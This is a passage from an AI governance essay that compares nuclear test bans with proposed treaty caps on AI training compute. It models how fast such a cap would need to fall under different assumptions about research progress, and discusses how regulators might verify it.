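The Reliable Replacement Warhead shows how hard it is to separate the two causes. This 2000s programme, which the United States cancelled, aimed to replace ageing warheads with a design that was easier to make and maintain and could enter service without a test. The National Research Council lists it with several other abandoned projects and attributes their failure as a group to technical or political objections, missing policy guidance and a lack of money. The Obama administration later prohibited work on new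 warheads, and the Trump administration has reversed that policy, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026).

The W93, a warhead for submarine missiles, is the closest the country has come to a new design since then. One official described it to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, as "the first truly all new warhead" in 40 years, and the government expects it to cost about $9.4 billion. But the Department of Energy (2023) promises that all its key nuclear components will be based on designs that are already deployed or tested, and that it will need no new test. Most of what is new is outside those components, including the vehicle that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere, as Exchange Monitor (2024) reports. The Department of Energy (2024) now includes this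 restriction in its definition of "warhead acquisition", which is obtaining a warhead that existing types can't replace but that is still based on tested designs.

Some people doubt that the W93 can stay within those bounds. Physics Today's *Take your pick* reports that many experts think a warhead with new nuclear components would have to be tested. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group critical of the programme, warns in *The W93 Warhead and Other Future New-Design Nuclear Weapons* (2022) that heavily modified parts could reduce confidence in the arsenal or lead the country to resume testing. The W93 is still in development, so it doesn't yet show how far designers can go without tests.

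### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A test ban can also erode skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. One designer tried to write a secret textbook on the subject and gave up. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 to 70 experienced designers.

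Early weapons programmes support the argument. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, first thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Within three years the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because the engineering was much harder than the physicists had expected. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945, but took four years to build its own. Much of that time went into creating an industry to make the materials, but Soviet scientists also had to repeat the American calculations and experiments.

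In an earlier pause, the United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. Some experienced staff left, and the younger designers came to trust their computer programs too much. When testing resumed, an explosion revealed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. In 1993, a group of 22 current and former leaders of Los Alamos discussed the same danger. One suggested that if the laboratories couldn't test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons, and the record of the meeting shows no objection.

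Weapons scientists had an interest in saying this, since some of them were campaigning against a test ban at the time. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the problem. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that laboratory managers later made the opposite case, that stewardship trains new scientists and develops their judgment much as testing once did. The managers also had an interest, because their budgets depended on the stewardship programme.

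The best-documented loss was of manufacturing knowledge. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a material used in the W76 warhead, in the mid-1990s. When it needed more, re-establishing the process was difficult and took until 2008. The knowledge was lost because production had stopped, which a test ban did not require.

### Did the bans freeze design?

One reading of this history is that the bans stopped countries from developing radically new designs. The National Research Council concluded that Russia and China were unlikely to be able to deploy new types of strategic weapon that fell outside the range of their past tests without several multi-kiloton tests. It thought monitoring stations would probably detect explosions of that size. The United States would have the same difficulty if it wanted a weapon that it couldn't certify from its test record.

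On the other reading, simulation preserved and extended the designers' competence. The National Research Council found that stewardship had organised past test results into a discipline with which the country could recreate any weapon type it had once tested. New facilities may extend that competence further. A private fusion plant under construction in New Mexico should, by the end of the decade, expose weapon parts to stresses like those of a nuclear blast, which would help designers check, among other things, that new designs have the intended effect.

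The two readings are compatible because they concern different kinds of design. Simulation has worked well for designs close to tested ones, but nobody has shown that it can replace tests for radically different ones. The United States has hardly tried to build a radically different weapon since the end of the Cold War, so the National Research Council's limit rests on the judgment of well-informed experts rather than on evidence from failed projects.

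The bans probably also preserved the lead of the countries that had tested the most. The United States conducted more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) warned that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would too, giving them a chance to catch up.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI governance do refer to test bans. In the notes to their draft AI treaty, Scher and colleagues mention the 1963 agreement along with limits on warships and missiles. They cite it as an example of rivals agreeing to restrict weapons, which is a different matter from using it to estimate how a cap would affect research. For that purpose, the main parts of the two cases correspond roughly as follows:

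| Nuclear weapons | AI under a cap | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test explosion | Training run too large for the cap | Developers can sell the model that a run produces |
| 150-kiloton limit of 1974 | Per-run cap | The 1974 limit did not have to fall over time |
| Simulation and laboratory experiments | Small training runs | A small run produces a working model |
| Archived test data | Results of large runs before the cap | Companies keep many results secret from one another |
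| Designers' judgment | Experience of running large clusters | AI researchers could keep practising below the cap |

The row on the 1974 limit may be the most relevant to a compute treaty, because most proposals would limit the size of training runs, not ban them. Designers kept producing new warheads for more than a decade under that limit. The comprehensive ban, which is more like a halt to all training, came much closer to stopping new designs. This difference supports the view that research would continue under a per-run cap. But tests of a few kilotons were enough for many purposes, so the 150-kiloton limit may have restricted designers less than a binding per-run cap would restrict AI researchers.

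Archived results would help AI developers as they helped weapons designers. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that had already trained much larger models would know how existing methods behave at every permitted size and well beyond. Their experience would be less useful for a new architecture, just as old test data are a poor guide to a radically new warhead. Developers without such records would start at a disadvantage unless the treaty required companies to publish them.

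#### Small models are real models

Improving a simulation only helps a weapons designer predict how a weapon would behave, whereas an AI researcher who improves a small model can put that model to use. The researcher can also measure the gain directly and apply the same method in a run just below the cap. Developers have to predict only the behaviour of larger models, which they do with scaling laws. So a cap would leave AI researchers with much better evidence about permitted systems than test bans left weapons designers.

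This also makes a loss of tacit knowledge less likely. Researchers would keep training models every day and would learn quickly when an idea failed. They might still lose the skill of keeping a run stable on tens of thousands of chips, as people lost the skill of making Fogbank. That loss would do little to slow progress below the cap, but it could delay a state that abandoned the treaty and tried to train a much larger model. The 1958 moratorium suggests that such a state's researchers might also trust predictions nobody had checked at full size for years.

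#### No natural threshold

The dividing line for a test ban is based on physics. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree that the 1996 treaty forbids any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, so they share a definition of a violation even when they dispute whether one occurred. Very small explosions are still hard to verify, as the dispute over China shows. The National Research Council expected on-site inspectors to find evidence of explosions above about 0.1 kilotons if they knew where to look, but inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force.

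Training compute has no such line. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would make training illegal above a set level, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls limits on large training runs an imprecise approach. Much of the danger may come from further training or heavy use of an existing model.

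A ban on nuclear explosions sets the limit at zero, so negotiators never have to lower it, although better simulations may weaken the ban's effect on weapons design. A compute cap would have to be lowered repeatedly, and each cut would rule out experiments that researchers had been relying on.

#### The substitute for testing was compute

American weapons designers coped without nuclear tests partly because the government gave them 100,000 times more computing power, which no treaty restricted. A per-run cap would leave AI developers in a similar position, but a cap on hardware or research compute would restrict both large training runs and the computing power developers could use to compensate. The history of test bans doesn't show how well researchers manage under both restrictions, but they would probably fare worse.

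Funding also mattered. The National Research Council made its optimistic conclusions conditional on sufficient resources and a national commitment, and it traced most of the concerns it investigated to inadequate support for people and facilities. Public funding has continued. NNSA still aims to sustain the arsenal without explosive tests, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), while it extends the life of one warhead, modifies another and develops the W93.

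#### Customers other than governments

Only governments buy nuclear warheads, so when the American government stopped ordering new ones, its few dozen designers had no other customer. No outside group could legally continue their work. AI developers have many commercial customers, and academics and volunteers do research without any, so no single buyer could end the work by withdrawing. A compute cap would therefore probably slow AI research less than the pause in new warheads after 1992 slowed weapons design, at least if the cap left plenty of compute for experiments.

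## How fast a cap would have to fall under each view

To hold capability steady, a cap has to fall as fast as training methods improve, so each view of how research would respond to the cap implies its own rate of decline. The rates here are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they extrapolate from a few uncertain estimates to conditions nobody has observed.

### If research continues at its old pace

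If a cap has no effect on research, methods might keep improving 3× a year, the rounded estimate from Ho and colleagues. To offset this, the cap would have to fall by a factor of 243 (3⁵) over five years. A cap that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would end at about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which a hundred H100s could perform in 12 days.

Small differences in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress make a large difference to how far a cap would have to fall over five years. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts past progress at about 2.1× a year, which would require a 41-fold fall. Whitfill and colleagues estimate roughly 3.5× a year from their comparison of open models, which would require a 525-fold fall. Epoch AI's best guess is 10× a year, which would require a 100,000-fold fall.

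### If gains depend on the size of training runs

According to Forethought, the efficiency of training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP doubles every 13 months, or grows about 1.9× a year. At that rate, the cap would have to fall about 25-fold in five years.

A falling cap could reduce the rate further, because it also shrinks the gains that depend on scale. The transformer's lead over the LSTM nearly halves with each tenfold drop in compute. If an invention with the same property gave a 77-fold gain at the original cap, it would give only about a 40-fold gain at a tenth of that cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress from 2012 to 2023 may have amounted to only a 20-fold gain. That is 1.3× a year, so a cap would have to fall about fourfold in five years to offset it.

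This assumes that the gain depends on the number of operations, but it may depend instead on how capable the model is. If earlier improvements help the new method as much as the old one, a developer gets the same gain from the new method with fewer operations, and lowering the cap to hold capability steady does not shrink that gain.

The 1.9× rate also includes the one-time gain from the transformer. The rate given earlier falls to about 17% a year without the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, though that figure also leaves out better training data. At 17% a year, a cap would have to fall only 2.2-fold in five years. If another invention brought a 77-fold gain in that period, the cap would have to fall about 170-fold, so the 25-fold fall implied by the 1.9× rate is far from either outcome.

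### If losing compute slows research by a fraction

With a compute exponent of 0.45, a single tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow algorithmic progress from 3× a year to about 1.5×, as calculated earlier. The cap would have to fall about 7-fold over five years. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents, it would have to fall 16-fold (for an exponent of 0.3) or 3-fold (for 0.7).

This calculation assumes that the cut happens on the first day, that research labour stays constant and that new ideas don't get harder to find. The last assumption probably makes the result too high. With the values used earlier, the equation from Whitfill and colleagues gives a 6-fold fall in five years if compute stops growing completely, even though nobody loses any chips. The equation leaves out research labour, so it probably overstates the slowdown.

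### If experiment compute falls with the cap

A treaty might cut experiment compute every time it lowered the training cap. Each improvement in efficiency would then lead to a lower cap, which would leave less compute for finding the next improvement.

Let a be the natural logarithm of the total efficiency gain since the treaty began. Efficiency has then risen by a factor of e^a, and the cap has fallen by the same factor. If experiment compute falls in step, it is e^(−a) of its original level. Raising that to the power 0.45 gives the pace of research relative to the start. The original pace is ln(3) a year, so

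da/dt = ln(3) × e^(−0.45a)

Multiplying both sides by e^(0.45a) and integrating from the start, when a is 0, gives

(e^(0.45a) − 1) / 0.45 = ln(3) × t

and therefore

e^a = (1 + 0.45 × ln(3) × t)^(1/0.45)

After five years the expression in brackets is about 3.47, and the cap has fallen about 16-fold. The cap falls 2.4-fold in the first year but only 1.4-fold in the fifth.

The feedback also makes the starting rate matter less. Starting rates of 2× and 10× a year lead to falls of 32-fold and 100,000-fold without the feedback, but 8-fold and 57-fold with it, because faster progress brings the cap down sooner, which then slows progress.

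Growing research labour can undo most of this. If labour doubles every year and has an exponent of 0.55, it multiplies the pace by 2^(0.55t):

da/dt = ln(3) × 2^(0.55t) × e^(−0.45a)

The same steps give

(e^(0.45a) − 1) / 0.45 = ln(3) × (2^(0.55t) − 1) / (0.55 × ln(2))

After five years the right-hand side is about 16.5, so e^(0.45a) is 8.4 and the cap has fallen about 114-fold. In this case the cap keeps falling, and its rate of decline settles at 2^(0.55/0.45), or about 2.3×, a year, the rate at which growing labour exactly makes up for shrinking compute.

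| Years since the start | Research unaffected | 13-month doubling | One tenfold cut in experiment compute | Experiment compute falls with the cap | The same, with labour doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 19 |
| 4 | 81 | 13 | 4.8 | 11 | 47 |
| 5 | 243 | 25 | 7 | 16 | 114 |

Each entry is the factor by which the cap has fallen since the treaty began. The cap falls less with a single tenfold cut to experiment compute than with repeated cuts, because the single cut takes full effect at once. When experiment compute falls with the cap, it takes more than three and a half years to reach a tenth of its original level. If a treaty made the tenfold cut on the first day and then kept cutting experiment compute in step with the cap, the cap would need to fall only 4-fold in five years.

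The 114-fold figure requires labour to become twice as productive every year, whether through faster researchers or AI assistance. Doubling the number of people would have a smaller effect. If AI systems did all the research and their chips were cut along with the rest, labour would shrink as fast as experiment compute, and the cap would have to fall only about 6.5-fold. But if better methods reduced the compute each AI system needed at the same rate, the remaining chips could run as many copies as before, so labour would stay constant and the cap would again have to fall 16-fold.

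The 114-fold figure also depends on labour being able to replace compute. If the elasticity of substitution in Whitfill and Wu's formula were 0.5 instead of 1, the cap would have to fall about 10-fold with constant labour and 13-fold with unlimited labour, so a growing workforce would make little difference.

The feedback disappears if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, as in the other version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate. Developers could then run as many of these experiments as before, and the cap would have to fall 243-fold.

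These differences matter even more for a long agreement. In a discussion of *AI 2040* by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one commenter proposes letting research continue but slowing it by heavily restricting the supply of compute, and guesses that this alone might often gain 15 to 30 years. Under the feedback equation with constant labour, the cap would have to fall 114-fold over 15 years, which inspectors might be able to enforce. If labour doubled every year, the cap would have to fall almost 600,000-fold, so one that began at 10²⁵ FLOP would end below 2 × 10¹⁹.

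### How the type of cap changes the result

A per-run cap alone would produce little of the slowdown in the last three columns of the table, because it doesn't limit total experiment compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and other research.

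If a per-run cap stopped OpenAI's final runs and the company moved those chips to experiments, its experiment compute would rise by about 11%. With an exponent of 0.45, research would speed up by about 5%, and the cap would have to fall roughly 310-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. The shares behind this estimate measure spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the exact figure means little, but it is clear enough that the cap would have to fall faster. A per-run cap could still slow progress by keeping developers from the scale at which some methods become useful, or by ruling out their largest experiments.

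A cap on research compute or hardware could reduce experiment compute, but it would not necessarily keep tightening as the training cap fell. A hardware cap would keep tightening only if governments repeatedly removed chips or switched them off. If they cut the stock of chips once and then lowered only the limit on each training run, the one-off cut would be a better guide to the fall in experiment compute than the training limit.

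The cap could fall most slowly under a research ban. If a ban cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, as Scher guesses, the cap would need to fall by only 5% to 42% in total over five years.

### Ideas that developers have not yet used

All these calculations assume that a slowdown in research affects new models immediately. In practice, developers take time to adopt a discovery, so they would still have a backlog of unused ideas when a treaty took effect.

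The dates in Barnett's catalogue give a rough idea of the delay between a method's publication and its use in a released model. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used a load-balancing method published four months earlier and built on a Meta paper about multi-token prediction from eight months earlier. It also drew on a June 2022 study of 8-bit number formats, published two and a half years earlier. After choosing a method, developers still have to train a model with it, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months.

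If developers take a year to adopt each discovery, models improve 3× in the first year whatever the treaty does to research. After a tenfold cut in experiment compute, the cap would then have to fall about 14-fold in five years instead of 7-fold. In the feedback case with constant labour, it would have to fall about 25-fold instead of 16-fold. A regulator who saw no slowdown in the first year therefore couldn't conclude that the cap had no effect on research.

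The time spent negotiating would add to the problem. Scher and colleagues warn that by the time an agreement takes effect, models trained at their proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will be more capable than they would be today, perhaps much more. If talks lasted two years and methods improved 3× a year, training at that limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

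### Fixing the decline in advance or measuring progress

A schedule based on a predicted slowdown could be badly wrong. Suppose negotiators expect algorithmic efficiency to grow 1.5× a year and lower the cap by that factor annually, but efficiency continues to grow 3× a year. After five years, efficiency has risen 243-fold and the cap has fallen less than 8-fold, so developers can train a model with about 32 times the effective compute that the cap originally allowed.

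Lowering the cap slowly can also prevent the slowdown in research that negotiators were counting on. In the feedback case, research slows only because experiment compute keeps falling. If governments lowered both the cap and experiment compute by a factor of 1.5 each year, the equation gives a 37-fold rise in efficiency over five years. Effective compute at the cap would then be almost five times its original level, even if the exponent of 0.45 were exactly right.

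Lowering the cap too fast also has drawbacks, because it would forbid useful models that pose little danger and because lower limits are harder to enforce. But governments could raise a cap that had fallen too far, while they might be unable to recall a dangerous model that someone had already trained and copied.

Most proposals provide for regular adjustment of the cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil under which member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Scher and colleagues would also let governments change the limits after the agreement takes effect. If governments forecast a rate of 1.5× a year and the true rate was 3×, accurate yearly reviews would let them correct the cap when it was only twice as high as it should be.

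Reviews would give companies a reason to hide their progress, and states could argue over every cut. A fixed schedule avoids those arguments and lets developers plan. A treaty could combine the two by lowering the cap by a factor of 3 each year by default and allowing a slower decline only after measurements showed that progress had slowed. Even that default would be too slow if Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year is right.

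Existing measurements wouldn't be good enough for this. Epoch AI notes that the error bars on published estimates run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. These estimates compare models that companies happened to release, often with unknown training compute. Regulators could instead run controlled tests to measure how much less compute the newest methods need than a reference method to reach a chosen level of capability. The reference should be the best method known when the treaty began, since comparison with an older one, such as the LSTM, can exaggerate progress.

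The tests would have to use runs close to the cap, since gains in very small or very large models may not apply there. At $2 an H100-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so governments could afford several a year. They would also need tests that developers couldn't prepare for, and a full count of training compute. That count would include post-training and the compute used to train any larger model whose outputs the developer used. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend.

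To predict the next year's decline, regulators would also have to know how much compute companies used for experiments, how fast their human and AI labour was growing, and which promising methods they had tested but not yet adopted. Companies publish little of this. Denain and Wu could calculate their shares for MiniMax and Z.ai only because both had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the stock exchange.

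Even good yearly measurements would come too late for another invention like the transformer. A 77-fold efficiency gain could make the cap far too high within months. Regulators would therefore need the power to lower it between reviews, and developers would have to report large gains before using them in a training run near the limit.
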